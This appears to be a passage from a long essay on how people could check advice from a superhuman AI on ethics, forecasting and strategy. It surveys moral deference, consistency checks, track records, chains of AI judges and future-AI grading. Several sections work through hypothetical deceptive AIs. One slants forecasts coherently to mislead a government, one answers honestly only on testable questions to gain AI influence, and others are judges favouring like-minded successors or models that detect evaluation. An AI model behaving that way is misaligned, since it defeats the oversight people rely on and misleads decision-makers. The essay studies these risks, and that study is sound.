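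Moral philosophers agree about some things, such as the wrongness of causing suffering for no reason, but often disagree about the questions people want help with. MedEthEx, an early program for advising doctors, learned from a medical ethicist's verdicts on cases such as a patient who refuses treatment. According to *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, the program needed one definite verdict for each case, so it couldn't learn from two ethicists who disagreed. Even perfect agreement among ethicists would be weak evidence by itself that they were right, just as agreement among astrologers would be weak evidence for astrology unless some of their predictions came true.

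### Ways of finding a moral expert

The philosopher Sarah McGrath believes that moral questions have correct answers and that people can learn them from others, just as they learn physics from physicists. She discussed this with Pierson and Gibert in *Sarah McGrath*, an episode of the podcast Bio(un)ethical. She sees nothing wrong in principle with relying on a moral expert, but thinks such experts are especially hard to identify.

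McGrath distinguishes pure from impure moral deference. In impure deference, one person relies on another's greater knowledge of the facts. For example, a student might write down a history professor's opinion of which Nazi was the worst because the professor knows more about what each of them did. In pure deference, both people know the same facts, and one adopts the other's moral view because the other seems better at moral judgment. McGrath's example is a man who tells people that eating meat is wrong because his wife said so, even though it seems fine to him.

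Much of an AI's moral advice could be impure, meaning that it relies on the AI knowing more than its user about nonmoral facts, such as what fish can feel or where a charity's money goes. Other people could check those facts, so the credentials problem is serious only for the moral judgment that remains once people agree on them.

Even there, the client usually has some evidence about whose judgment to trust. Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, retells an example from the philosopher Karen Jones about a man called Peter, who opposes sexism but is bad at spotting it. He recognises flagrant cases, and can sometimes see a subtle one once somebody has explained it. Jones thinks he should believe the women he knows when they call a man sexist, even where he can't see why. Peter has some evidence that they judge better than he does, because he has sometimes come to see that they were right. He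 doesn't need an expert on all of morality either, since, as Hills writes, "We just need someone who is right about this one".

This does address Cholbi's second step, since Peter needs to know only some of the answers. But it assumes that advisers who are right in the cases Peter can follow are also right in the cases he can't. The assumption is plausible for women who have dealt with sexism all their lives. It is less safe for a superhuman mind, which could easily work out which cases Peter can follow.

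The philosopher David Enoch describes something closer to a track record. When a war breaks out, he tends to think his country is in the right, and a few weeks later he is ashamed of having thought so. His colleague Alon condemns each war from the first day. When the next war begins, Enoch thinks he should side with Alon, even if they know the same facts, because he has repeatedly come to agree with Alon later.

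The test is only as reliable as Enoch's later judgment, and Alon's record might show calmness more than any special moral knowledge. An AI could also build such a record dishonestly, by persuading its user in the weeks after giving its verdict. To prevent this, it could put its verdict in a sealed file and not discuss the subject until the user had reached a settled opinion.

Rodríguez-López and Rueda defend the possibility that an AI could be a moral expert in a more modest way. *Limitations of Computational Morality* cites them and notes that the assumptions behind this possibility still need examination. In response to Cholbi's worry, Rodríguez-López and Rueda say that everybody has practice in moral life and can often recognise a good argument. They think a moral expert should explain the reasons for and against each option instead of issuing orders. Their model is SocrAI, a chatbot that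 other philosophers had proposed but that didn't exist when they wrote. It would supply facts, clarify ambiguous terms, point out bad logic and question its users about their views, without taking sides on values.

Users could check much of this, because a contradiction is usually easy to see once pointed out. SocrAI largely avoids the credentials problem by not giving verdicts, so it doesn't show how to recognise an AI whose verdicts are right. Neutrality would also be hard to confirm. An assistant that pointed out every weakness in the case for eating meat, but only half the weaknesses in the case against it, could persuade users to become vegetarian without ever stating an opinion.

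### Deferring to someone who is right

Even if people could be sure that an AI's moral verdicts were correct, many philosophers would still see something wrong with moral deference, which means adopting a moral view because someone else holds it, without seeing the reasons for it. Fileva (2022), in *Moral Testimony and Collective Moral Governance*, contrasts it with letting a friend work out the tip in a restaurant. Nobody objects to that, even if you could easily do the sum, but people expect you at least to try to think through a moral question yourself.

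Hills's explanation is that deference doesn't give people moral understanding, because that understanding involves abilities, such as judging a new case correctly, which people learn by practice, just as they learn to swim. She also thinks that an action has full moral worth only if the person does it for the reasons that make it right. A shopkeeper who gives the correct change because someone told him to has acted rightly, but his action lacks full moral worth. Even so, she thinks it would be better for some people to defer to someone who can tell them what to do.

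Sreenivasan (2015), in *A Plea for Moral Deference*, thinks even this concedes too much. He imagines that a poor cousin of yours is coming to town for a job interview and needs somewhere to stay. Your flat is tiny. You could let him sleep on the floor, pay for a hotel you can barely afford, or ask a friend with a spare couch to put him up. You don't know whether generosity requires you to pay for the hotel. Gina, whom you know to be a good judge of generosity, says it doesn't, and you believe her without seeing why.

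Sreenivasan agrees that it would be better to understand. But if you can't, you can only believe Gina, guess or do nothing. None of these will give you understanding, so its value is no reason to reject her advice. If you could have understood but didn't bother, you did something wrong, but you would have done the same wrong by guessing. *Testimony and moral understanding* (2013) similarly argues, in reply to Hills, that relying on testimony may be less than ideal without being bad.

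This is convincing for a single decision but less convincing for a habit, because what you can understand next year depends partly on how much you practise this year. Someone who consults Gina about every guest may never learn to judge generosity, much as students with a plain AI tutor did worse once they had to work without it.

Fileva offers a different explanation, which matters more for AI. She attributes the unease about moral deference to people's shared role in governing their moral community. If you believe Gina about your cousin, many other people in town still think about generosity for themselves. But if a hundred million people took their moral views from one AI and it was wrong about something, few of them would be able to notice.

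*Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* suggests that moral deference looks suspicious for the same reason as deferring to someone no better placed than you to know the answer. If so, the suspicion would not apply to a mind that was much better at moral reasoning. But people would have to know it was better, which brings back the credentials problem.

### Advice with reasons

These objections to deference don't apply in the same way to an adviser who gives reasons. Suppose a woman asks an AI whether to tell a friend that the friend's fiancé has been unfaithful. If the AI only said yes, she would have nothing but its testimony to go on. But it might add that the friend is about to sign a mortgage with him and would want to know first. The woman may have overlooked the mortgage, and she can now judge for herself how much it matters.

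If she is persuaded, she is no longer deferring. Fileva observes that once you believe something for reasons you grasp, you could keep believing it even if the person who gave you those reasons changed their mind. The woman could also use the same reason in other cases, such as if another friend were about to lend money to a dishonest partner. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* argues that people can gain moral understanding from this kind of cooperative testimony.

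Written reasons may be limited in what they can convey. *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* objects that Hills's list of abilities leaves out the importance of first-hand experience. Someone who has never been betrayed might follow every word about the fiancé and still not grasp how bad it would be to find out after the wedding.

An AI that gives its reasons avoids the objection to deference, but it could still manipulate the woman by leaving out facts, such as that the friend already knows or once said she would never want to be told. Weighing the reasons is therefore only a partial check. Under the checkable-only rule, the woman could confirm the date of the mortgage but could not rely on the AI's judgment that the date matters more than the friend's peace of mind.

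### If moral truth depends on reflection

How much of an AI's moral advice people can check also depends on what, if anything, makes moral claims true, which is a question in metaethics. Moral realists hold that moral truths don't depend on what anyone thinks. Others hold that what is right depends on what people would endorse after careful reflection. If they are correct, the advice to stop eating meat implies a prediction that people who reflect carefully will come to agree with it.

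Researchers could test that prediction. They might recruit several hundred people who eat meat and see nothing wrong with it, and record the AI's forecast of what each will think in six months. The participants would then read the best arguments on both sides, question farmers and biologists, and visit a slaughterhouse. The AI couldn't take part, because it might persuade people to adopt the views it had forecast. Its forecasts would also have to be more accurate than predicting that nobody changes their mind, which might be very accurate already.

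If hardly anyone moved towards the AI's view, that would count against its advice. If most people did, that would be some support but not proof, because the theory is about reflection with full information and no bias, and the participants would have only six months, along with jobs and families. Somebody would also have to decide what counts as reflecting well. A vegetarian might think the visit to the slaughterhouse is essential, while a farmer might call it an attempt to shock people into agreement. An experiment can't settle this disagreement because it is partly moral.

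People might also end up with different views depending on where they started. On a relativist theory this need not be a problem, because the same advice could be right for one person and wrong for another. The AI would then have to predict what each client would endorse, and clients could check some of these predictions by waiting.

Some theories base morality on people's own commitments without making it testable in this way. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard argues that being an agent at all commits a person to Kant's categorical imperative, the principle that you should act only on rules you could will everyone to follow. People would have to evaluate her argument to find out whether she is right, because asking them what they endorse wouldn't show it.

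For a realist, the experiment is evidence only if reflection tends to lead people towards the truth. Nobody can confirm that without some other way to find the truth. If there are no moral truths, an AI can't be an expert on them, though it could still correct its users' factual and logical errors.

### A valid argument for a repugnant conclusion

Suppose an AI is advising a minister on population policy and asks her to compare three worlds. A welfare level of 0 means a life that is neither good nor bad for the person living it, and a level of 1 or 3 means a life barely worth living.

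| World | Who lives there | Welfare of each person |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 billion people | 100 |
| B | The same 10 billion people | 101 |
| | 990 billion extra people | 1 |
| C | The same 1,000 billion people as in B | 3 |

The AI then argues from three premises.

1. B is better than A, because everyone in A is better off in B, and the extra people all have lives worth living.
2. C is better than B, because it contains the same people, their welfare is equal, and its total is 3,000 billion instead of 2,000 billion.
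3. If C is better than B, and B is better than A, then C is better than A.

It follows that a trillion people with lives barely worth living would be better than ten billion people with excellent lives. The AI recommends that the government work towards C. The philosopher Derek Parfit made a version of this argument famous, and he called this kind of conclusion repugnant.

The minister can check that the argument is valid and still reject its conclusion. Validity shows only that the three premises and her conviction that C is not better than A can't all be true. Any three of these four claims make a valid argument against the fourth. She could therefore ask the AI to argue from her conviction and premises 2 and 3 that premise 1 is false. That argument would be just as valid, and its premises might look just as attractive. The original argument was persuasive partly because the AI presented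 her conviction as the claim to reject.

If she is 95 percent sure of each premise, the chance that at least one is false is no more than 15 percent, so she should be at least 85 percent sure of the conclusion. But she is also 90 percent sure that the conclusion is false, so some of her degrees of confidence have to change. She may reasonably remain confident that the conclusion is false even if she can't say which premise is wrong. Fileva notes that people sometimes resist the philosopher Peter Singer's arguments in this way, because they find them unintuitive but can't identify a flaw. Others may think these people are mistaken, but they don't usually think it improper to judge an argument this way.

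Repugnance can mislead, though. Many white Americans once found marriage between black and white people repugnant, and a rule of never accepting a repugnant conclusion would have kept them from correcting their error. The minister should ask what might be distorting her reaction. People can hardly imagine a trillion lives, so she may be giving too little weight to so many small benefits. She should be equally suspicious of the premises' appeal, because a superhuman AI could have searched through millions of arguments for the one she would find hardest to resist.

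The AI's own opinion might also be evidence. Suppose that after all this she gives the conclusion a 10 percent chance of being true. If the AI endorsed 80 percent of true moral claims and 20 percent of false ones, its endorsement should raise her estimate to about 31 percent. But because of the credentials problem, she doesn't know how reliable the AI is.

She shouldn't adopt the policy. Once a trillion people exist, no later government can decently reverse the decision, so adopting it wrongly would do much more harm than spending a few more years arguing about it if the AI is right. But she shouldn't forget the argument, because it shows that at least one thing she believes is false. She can pick the claim she is least sure of and ask the AI what else she would have to give up if she rejected it. If she rejects premise 1, for example, she has to explain why adding people who are glad to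 be alive, without making anyone worse off, doesn't always make the world better. She can check each step of the AI's answer, and it may change her mind about more ordinary policies.

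## What partial checks can recover

A consistency check tests whether an adviser's answers to related questions fit together when nobody knows the right ones. Suppose an AI tells a minister that the chance of a war next year is 30 percent and, in a separate conversation, that the chance of no war is 60 percent. The two figures should add up to 100 percent, so she can tell that at least one is wrong without knowing anything about the dispute. She is doing the same kind of check on a set of beliefs when she asks what else she must give up if she rejects a premise.

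People have also proposed judging an AI by its record on testable questions, having each generation of AIs judge the next, and having future AIs grade today's advice. These partial checks work better when the adviser makes honest mistakes than when it is trying to deceive.

### Contradictions in chess, forecasts and bail decisions

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) applies the method to chess, forecasting and law. The main chess engine tested, Leela Chess Zero, plays far better than any human. It scores each position from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. If a position has no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating or reflecting the board makes no difference to the game, so the score should stay the same. In 200,000 random positions of this kind, the score changed by more than 0.1 in 6.1 percent and by more than 0.5 in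 0.09 percent.

The score should also stay about the same after the engine's own recommended move. It changed by more than 0.1 in 2.6 percent of 400,000 positions from a database of games. In one, the engine gave Black a 68 percent chance of winning and recommended a rook move, then put Black's chance at zero after it. The move had given White a chance to checkmate. A beginner could spot that contradiction, although no human could reliably beat the engine.

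Serious failures were rare, but a deliberate search found more. The search program started from random positions, repeatedly modified those with the worst contradictions, and found up to nine times as many large failures as random sampling did.

The forecasting test used two older language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Each contradiction was scored from 0 to 1, and those above 0.2 counted as strong.

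| What should hold | Strong failures, GPT-3.5 | Strong failures, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The chances of an event and its opposite add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording a question doesn't change the answer | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Sports records and running totals move in only one direction | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Conditional probabilities obey Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

Telling GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite reduced its strong failures with opposites to 2.9 percent but raised its failures with rewording to 17.3 percent. An AI can therefore get better at passing one check without becoming more consistent in general.

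In the legal tests, GPT-3.5 decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects. In 78 cases it refused bail but granted it when the researchers made the suspect's criminal record worse. Another model predicted whether cases involved a human rights violation. Rewording the fact it weighted most heavily reversed half of its predictions of no violation.

### Consistency as a warning sign

Later researchers measured inconsistency by the money a trader could make from it. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) describe an AI that gave probabilities of 40 percent and 38.33 percent to two neighbouring ranges for a stock's return, but 81.67 percent to the two ranges combined. Suppose a trader can buy and sell bets priced at these probabilities, with each winning bet paying a dollar. Buying bets on both ranges costs 78.33 cents, and selling a bet on the combined range brings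 in 81.67 cents. The payouts cancel whatever the stock does, so the trader keeps 3.34 cents.

The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that a set of forecasts obeys the laws of probability exactly when no combination of bets against them guarantees a profit. A computer can therefore search every combination at once. If it finds no guaranteed profit, no further test of the same forecasts can reveal a contradiction.

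Models that contradict themselves more are often less accurate. Andrews and Sarkar compared 15 models and found a rank correlation of 0.91 between inconsistency and forecasting error. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, found that some checks were much more informative than others. On questions from forecasting websites, inconsistency in conditional probabilities had a correlation of 0.92 with forecasting error. Inconsistency between forecasts for an event and its opposite had a correlation of 0.60 on those questions and −0.36 on questions written from news articles. Part of the relationship may exist only because better models are both more consistent and more accurate.

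It is useful to know which of an adviser's answers to doubt. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) gave seven recent models problems with known probabilities, such as judging a claim from sources with different track records. He asked each model for the overall probability and, separately, for the pieces needed to calculate it. In every model, larger gaps between the stated and calculated probabilities went with larger errors, with correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. An official could use such gaps to decide which of an honest adviser's answers need a second look.

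Consistency checks now find few contradictions in the best models' probability estimates. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 contradicted themselves by less than 2 percentage points on average, but they still missed the true probabilities by the equivalent of 8 or 9 points on a probability near 50 percent. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) had already found that most models handled simple logical relationships between questions correctly.

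A contradiction also doesn't show which answer is wrong. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, imagine an AI that gives a candidate a 40 percent chance of winning by at least 1 percent of the vote and a 50 percent chance of winning by at least 5 percent. Changing both figures to 45 percent removes the contradiction. If the true figures are 50 and 40, both forecasts improve. If they are 40 and 30, the first forecast was right and the change makes it wrong.

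In forecasting experiments, one method of repairing contradictory forecasts removed every contradiction of the kinds compared but increased forecasting error by about 4 percent. Training a model to read the reasoning behind related forecasts before revising them worked better, reducing error by 9.3 percent and contradictions by between 82 and 90 percent. Without the reasoning, error fell by only 2.7 percent, so comparing the arguments seems to have recovered information that the numbers alone did not contain.

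### A slanted forecast

Some false forecasts are perfectly consistent. Paleka and colleagues note that an AI could pass several of their checks by answering 50 percent to every question. Andrews and Sarkar describe a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150 percent. Anyone would notice these forecasts, but a deceiver could choose consistent ones that are less obviously false.

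Suppose a government asks how a border dispute will end. An honest adviser would give compromise a probability of 0.5, stalemate 0.3 and war 0.2. A dishonest adviser wants the government to neglect its defences, so it doubles the weight of compromise. The weights are now 1.0, 0.3 and 0.2, so it divides each by their sum, 1.5, to get probabilities that add up to 1.

| Outcome | Honest forecast | Slanted forecast |
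|---|---|---|
| Compromise | 0.5 | 0.667 |
| Stalemate | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| War | 0.2 | 0.133 |

The slanted forecast is as coherent as the original. The dishonest adviser can answer every related question by adding or dividing these three numbers, so its answers will be consistent. For example, it will put the chance of no compromise at 0.333, and the chance of war if there is no compromise at 0.133 ÷ 0.333, or 0.4. The honest adviser would also give 0.4 for the second. Questioning several copies separately wouldn't expose the slant, because each copy could apply the same slant without communicating with the others.

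Events would expose the slant only slowly. A compromise would favour the slanted forecast by 4 to 3, and either of the other outcomes would favour the honest one by 3 to 2. If the honest probabilities are right, reaching odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the honest adviser would take about 50 similar disputes on average. The dishonest adviser could avoid even this slow exposure by slanting only the forecast it cared about.

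Fluri and colleagues hope that consistency checks might catch lies, since it is easier to be consistent when telling the truth. This hope is reasonable for an adviser that invents each lie separately, but much weaker for a superhuman one, which could keep its story straight. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, warns that the beliefs and goals behind perfectly coherent choices "could be terrible". Likewise, a slaveholder's moral views might have contained no contradictions.

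### Shulman's plan

An adviser's record on testable questions gives some evidence that its answers are true as well as coherent. Carl Shulman proposes using such records to choose an adviser on questions that nobody can test. *Can AI do philosophy?*, a 2026 guest essay for Forethought by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, describes the plan. Developers would build several superintelligent AIs that reason in different ways. One might rely heavily on intuitions about particular cases, while another might prefer simple theories even when they fit the data slightly less well. People would find out which AI did best in mathematics, science and forecasting, then ask it about ethics and other untestable subjects.

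The essay supports this with an analogy to human evolution. Evolution selected people for surviving and reproducing, not for doing philosophy, but the general reasoning ability it produced also works on questions people can't test. For instance, people know that stars continue to exist after moving too far away to be observed. If good reasoning carries over like this, the AI that reasons best about testable questions is also the best one to ask about untestable ones.

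This is plausible for long-range forecasts, which require many of the same skills as short-range ones, but less so for ethics. Two honest AIs could be equally good at physics, yet one might accept any conclusion that follows from attractive premises, however repugnant it seems, while the other sometimes treats repugnance as evidence against a premise. They would give the minister opposite advice about a trillion lives barely worth living, and no result in physics would show which to believe. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that being right about morality may depend on starting with the right intuitions.

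A dishonest AI creates a worse problem. Suppose method A answers every question honestly, while method B answers honestly whenever people could find out the truth and otherwise gives whatever answer will increase the influence of AIs. The two methods give the same answers to every testable question, so they get the same score however many such questions people ask, and Shulman's plan provides no basis for choosing between them.

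*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result about training, that feedback on an AI's behaviour can't guarantee honesty even if all of that feedback is correct. In the paper's example, an engineer trains an AI to say whether pieces of code are correct, and all of the engineer's labels are accurate. The AI could learn to report whether the code is correct or to predict what the engineer would say. These two approaches give different answers only when the code contains a flaw too subtle for the engineer to notice.

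The theorem rules out certainty but doesn't establish how often training would produce a dishonest AI, so the plan might still work most of the time. Examiners could also make method B harder to follow by asking questions that they can answer but the AI thinks nobody can, such as what a sealed archive contains. An AI that couldn't tell which questions were tests would have to answer all of them honestly to be safe. However, examiners couldn't disguise a question like whether eating meat is wrong in this way, because the AI would know that no archive holds the answer.

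A reader of the essay suggested adjusting for known differences between testable and untestable subjects. Bentham's Bulldog replied that the plan should probably include untestable questions whose answers people are already confident about. An AI that approved of slavery would fail, so the check would help eliminate honest AIs with bad intuitions, but a deceptive AI could still pass because it would know which answer people expected.

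### A ladder of judges

The same essay describes a plan that relies on judges instead of known answers. Philosophers would assess how well AIs reason, without marking them down for reaching unwelcome conclusions, and developers would use these assessments to train the AIs to reason better. If philosophers can recognise work slightly better than their own, this should produce AIs that are slightly better at philosophy than the philosophers are. Those AIs would then assess the next generation, which would assess the one after that.

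The ladder works only if recognising good work is easier than producing it. This is clearly true of mathematical proofs. Many philosophers can also see that Derek Parfit's work is excellent, though few could have written it, but one reader questioned whether the same is true of philosophy in general. The evidence there is weaker, because judges may be responding to good prose, as the raters of moral advice may have been.

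Small steps give the ladder an advantage over asking people to judge a superhuman mind directly. The beginner in Deception Chess could hardly follow a discussion among his much stronger advisers, but he might have learned to judge someone a little better than himself. But the ladder needs many small steps. Suppose each generation has a 95 percent chance of choosing successors that actually reason better, rather than only seeming to. If the chances are independent, ten steps will all succeed about 60 percent of the time, and twenty about 36 percent.

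Judges can also pass on their own mistakes. Suppose the philosophers are a little too willing to accept arguments for eating meat. AIs that notice this can get better marks by making such arguments, and may apply the same standard when they become judges. Friedl and colleagues prove that, in their model, if a judge's mistakes follow a pattern the AI can learn, an AI that performs as well as possible will predict the judge's verdict instead of reporting its own beliefs.

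People could build several ladders with different philosophers at the bottom and see where the AIs at the top agree. If one ladder produced a brilliant Kantian and another a brilliant utilitarian, people would at least know that the method hadn't settled the question. Agreement would be some evidence of truth, but the philosophers might all have started with the same mistake.

A dishonest judge would do more damage than a mistaken one. It could give high marks to successors that shared its aims, and they could do the same for theirs. The philosophers could test the AIs just above them with essays containing deliberate errors, but a dishonest judge that recognised the tests would mark those essays fairly. The philosophers couldn't assess the work at the top themselves, which is why they need the ladder.

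### Grades from future AIs

People could wait for better judges instead of building them now. *6 (Potential) Misconceptions about AI Intellectuals* (Gooen, 2025) argues that people underrate AI's potential for high-level strategic thinking. In the discussion of that post, Gooen proposed a way to evaluate an AI's strategic advice. An AI or a person recommends a strategy today, and in ten years the most trusted AI available grades it numerically. Meanwhile, forecasters predict the grade, so people who need to act now have an estimate of what a better judge would think.

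The incentive resembles reciprocal scoring, except that forecasters try to match a later, better-informed judge instead of each other. This is an improvement. If nearly everyone today believes something false about vaccines, a forecaster who knows better has a reason to say so, because they can expect the later judge to have discovered the mistake.

The future AI wouldn't have to grade every strategy. If organisers select one in twenty at random and pay forecasters twenty times as much for those, the average reward for careful work is the same as if every strategy were graded. In a small experiment with people, a researcher spent six hours evaluating eight claims on which others had made predictions. She then chose two at random and spent another three hours on each to check her verdicts. This suggests the procedure is practical, but not that anyone can predict the judgment of an AI ten years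 from now.

Gooen is also working on a version that doesn't require waiting. According to Foresight Institute's *Ozzie Gooen*, his 2026 project uses language models to evaluate strategy documents. Current models can give useful criticism, but they may share mistakes that are common today.

Forecasters who are paid to predict a grade have to predict the grader's errors too. By the time a future AI grades the decision to build vaccine factories, it will be clear whether the vaccines worked, but the AI will still have to estimate how much time the spending saved. If it gives too much credit to risky decisions that happened to succeed, forecasters should allow for that, and the predicted grades will contain the same error.

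The grader may also be dishonest. Suppose an honest grader would give a good plan 70 out of 100 and a bad plan 20, while a dishonest grader that secretly favoured the bad plan would give the good plan 10 and the bad one 90. If forecasters think there is a 10 percent chance that the grader is dishonest, they should predict 64 for the good plan and 27 for the bad one, so the good plan still has the higher predicted grade. If the chance is above about 38 percent, they should predict a higher grade for the bad plan. Bad advice could raise that chance, for instance by persuading a government to let the adviser's developer choose the grader.

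### Training without a reason to deceive

All these methods would be more useful if people had separate reasons to believe that an adviser was honest. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) argues that a different kind of training could provide such reasons. Ordinary training often rewards an AI for answers that people like, which can teach it to influence them. The paper proposes training an AI to make predictions from a fixed set of data and never rewarding it for what happens when people use those predictions.

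An AI trained on fixed data would still make honest mistakes. But to steer a government into a disaster, it would usually need to underestimate the danger in many related answers, and training would not reward it for doing so. Bengio and colleagues prove, under certain assumptions, that the probability of getting a dangerous AI is at most C × R. R is the largest share of dangerous AIs among possible AIs that do equally well in training, and C is the most that training could multiply that share by. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the probability would be at most one in 10,000.

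Those figures are invented. Bengio and colleagues give reasons to expect both numbers to be small but haven't measured them. R may be hard to estimate because, as in the slanted forecast, a single rule such as "double the weight of compromise" can produce many false answers that support each other. Bengio and colleagues also acknowledge that an AI might have beliefs it can't put into words, which people couldn't discover by asking. Testing might not reveal those beliefs either, because they note that AI systems have begun to detect when someone is evaluating them and adjust their behaviour.

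People can combine these methods with checks suited to particular kinds of advice. For example, they can test explanations on new problems, test business advice through random assignment, use reciprocal scoring for forecasts, and compare rival advisers. A combination will catch more honest errors than any single check, as long as the checks don't all miss the same ones.

| Check | What it catches | What gets past it |
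|---|---|---|
| Consistency check | Answers that contradict each other | False answers that fit together |
| Record on testable questions (Shulman's plan) | Poor reasoning on questions people can test | Errors or lies confined to questions they can't test |
| Ladder of judges | Faults that each judge can see in a slightly better reasoner | Mistakes that judges pass on, and judges that favour successors with their own aims |
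| Grades from future AIs | Errors that forecasters expect a better-informed AI to find | The future grader's own errors and hidden aims |
| New problems | Explanations that fail in a new case | False explanations that give the right answer in every case tried |
| Random assignment | Advice that does no good on average | Bad advice on rare decisions, including from an adviser that waits for high stakes |
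| Reciprocal scoring | Careless forecasts | Errors that all the forecasters share |
| Rival advisers | Errors and biases that only one adviser has | Errors and aims that the advisers share |

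## How much value the rule gives up

Nobody seems to have measured how much value the checkable-only rule would give up. Measuring it directly would require comparing two similar societies, one that took any advice from a superhuman mind and one that took only outputs it could check. Even then, people might disagree about which society had turned out better. A smaller test might be possible in a strategy game, where some players could ask an AI anything and others could use only what they could check. The agreed scoring would show which group did better, but the result would depend on whether the AI was honest.

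We can still compare the seven cases by what people would keep and what they would lose.

| Kind of knowledge | Survives under the strict rule | Also survives if people allow partial checks | Lost either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical explanation | The proof, and every step of the explanation | The claim that this is the real reason, once it has worked on new problems | Explanations too hard for anyone to follow |
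| Laboratory know-how | Devices and instructions that people can safely try | Instructions that fail at first, from a teacher whose small predictions come true | Machines and treatments too dangerous to try |
| Strategy in games | Forced wins and match results | Moves from an engine with a good record | Good moves from an engine that may want its client to lose |
| Business advice | Facts, arithmetic and trial results | Advice on common decisions from an adviser that did well in trials | Advice on mergers and other rare decisions |
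| Long-range forecasts | Short-range forecasts, once events settle them | Forecasts in fields where a record has built up | Warnings of catastrophes that have never happened |
| Political advice | Facts and short-range forecasts | Estimates on which rival advisers agree | Judgments that rival advisers might all get wrong |
| Moral advice | Nonmoral facts and exposed contradictions | Reasons that people can weigh for themselves | Correct verdicts whose reasons people can't see |

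In mathematics, laboratory work and games, people keep the theorem, the laser or the win, and what they lose is mostly help in learning to produce another. In business, forecasting, politics and ethics, they keep the facts but often lose the recommendation they asked for. The table doesn't measure how much each entry is worth, and one correct warning of a catastrophe could be worth more than all the other entries combined.

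### Why the loss may be small

A superhuman mind that could deliver only checkable outputs would still be very useful. It could supply proofs, verified software, batteries that engineers can build and test, and medicines that doctors can try in randomized trials. A new drug can cure patients who don't know how the AI thought of it. Even in a pandemic, the rule would allow better virus sensors and vaccine designs, which might save more lives than advice on how to pay for them.

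Tegmark wants to use the most powerful AIs in roughly this way. If a researcher found a new algorithm for flying a rocket to the space station, he says, people would ask for the algorithm as code and verify it rather than put the researcher on board to steer. Tegmark would treat a neural network the same way, letting it learn a task and then extracting what it has learned as software with a proof.

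In an earlier talk, Tegmark described a small demonstration in which he and a colleague trained a neural network to add binary numbers. The network added perfectly, but nobody could see how. An automated tool then analyzed the network and wrote a Python program that did the same thing. They translated the program into Dafny, the verification language, and proved that the program adds any two numbers correctly, including numbers that were not in the network's training data.

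Addition is a toy example, as Tegmark says, so it only slightly supports his conjecture that smarter networks will be able to put a larger share of their knowledge into verified code. But AI systems are getting better at proving that programs written by people meet their specifications. They succeeded 96 percent of the time by November 2025, up from 68 percent a year earlier.

Even if the conjecture is true, the amount of knowledge that people can't extract could grow. Suppose today's AI has 100 units of knowledge and people can extract 10 percent, leaving 90 units. If a later AI has 10,000 units and people can extract 60 percent, 4,000 units remain. These might also include the most valuable ones, because a proof that software is correct needs a specification, and nobody knows how to write one for a wise foreign policy.

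People could do the rest of the thinking themselves, with better facts than they have now. A parliament that knew exactly what fish can feel would still have to decide how much their pain matters, but it would make fewer mistakes than one that was guessing. Its members would also get practice in moral judgment that they would miss if they adopted an AI's verdicts.

Some of the excluded advice would have been worthless anyway. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* uses the term "counterfeit utility" for AI output that scores well on whatever people measure but fails to do what they wanted. People lose no real benefit when they refuse such output, so counting all the refused advice would overstate how much value the rule gives up.

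### Why it may be large

In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Shulman warned against imagining a future with wonderful technology in which governments are no better run and voters are no better at spotting politicians' lies. A strict checkable-only rule might produce something close to that future, in which people have far more powerful tools but only somewhat better judgment about how to use them.

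Good advice in a single crisis could be worth a great deal. If Shulman is right that COVID-19 did more than $10 trillion of damage, advice that prevented a tenth of it would have been worth over $1 trillion.

Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) think the stakes are much larger than this. In *No Easy Eutopia*, they argue that most of the value humanity could achieve lies in a narrow range of futures. They imagine a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people are free and wonderfully happy, war has ended and nature has recovered. Even this world could have a serious flaw that its inhabitants didn't notice. They might own conscious digital beings as property, for example, or have the wrong idea of what makes a life go well.

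Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest treating the value of the future as the product of many factors. If there are ten, and humanity achieves 80 percent of what is possible on each, the product is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent of the possible value. If one factor is close to zero, the product is too, even if the others are high.

Bentham's Bulldog (2026) applies a similar argument to AI in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, using an example from population ethics. On one theory, the best world has the greatest total welfare. On another, an extra life improves the world only if its welfare is above some critical level. If the first theory is right, the second theory's best world might achieve only about 1 percent of the possible value, and if the second is right, the first theory's best world might be worse than an empty one. His guesses imply that a future aimed at no particular moral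 theory would have less than 1 percent of the value of the best future.

No test can settle which theory is right, so the rule would exclude the answer even if an AI had it. In his essay on AI and philosophy, Bentham's Bulldog estimates about a 60 percent chance that people could in principle build AIs that discover the right answers to important moral questions.

The size of these losses depends partly on how Moorhouse and MacAskill measure value. By their definition, a future has 60 percent of the value of the best one if a guarantee of it is as good as a gamble with a 60 percent chance of the best future and a 40 percent chance of extinction. Anyone who would refuse that gamble and take the common-sense utopia must think the utopia has more than 60 percent of the possible value, and therefore that its hidden flaws remove less than 40 percent. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that their view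 isn't intuitively obvious, but they conclude that it is probably right.

The rule may not cause all of this loss. Bentham's Bulldog expects that if AIs reported surprising moral truths, most people wouldn't believe them or wouldn't care. If so, letting people accept moral advice from AIs would gain little, because most would ignore it. He proposes going much further than advice and having AIs make most high-stakes decisions. He would first require strong evidence that the AIs had no hidden aims, and a period in which they made good low-stakes decisions, such as running a company. But an AI with hidden aims that was waiting for higher stakes would also run the company well.

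### Lost or only late

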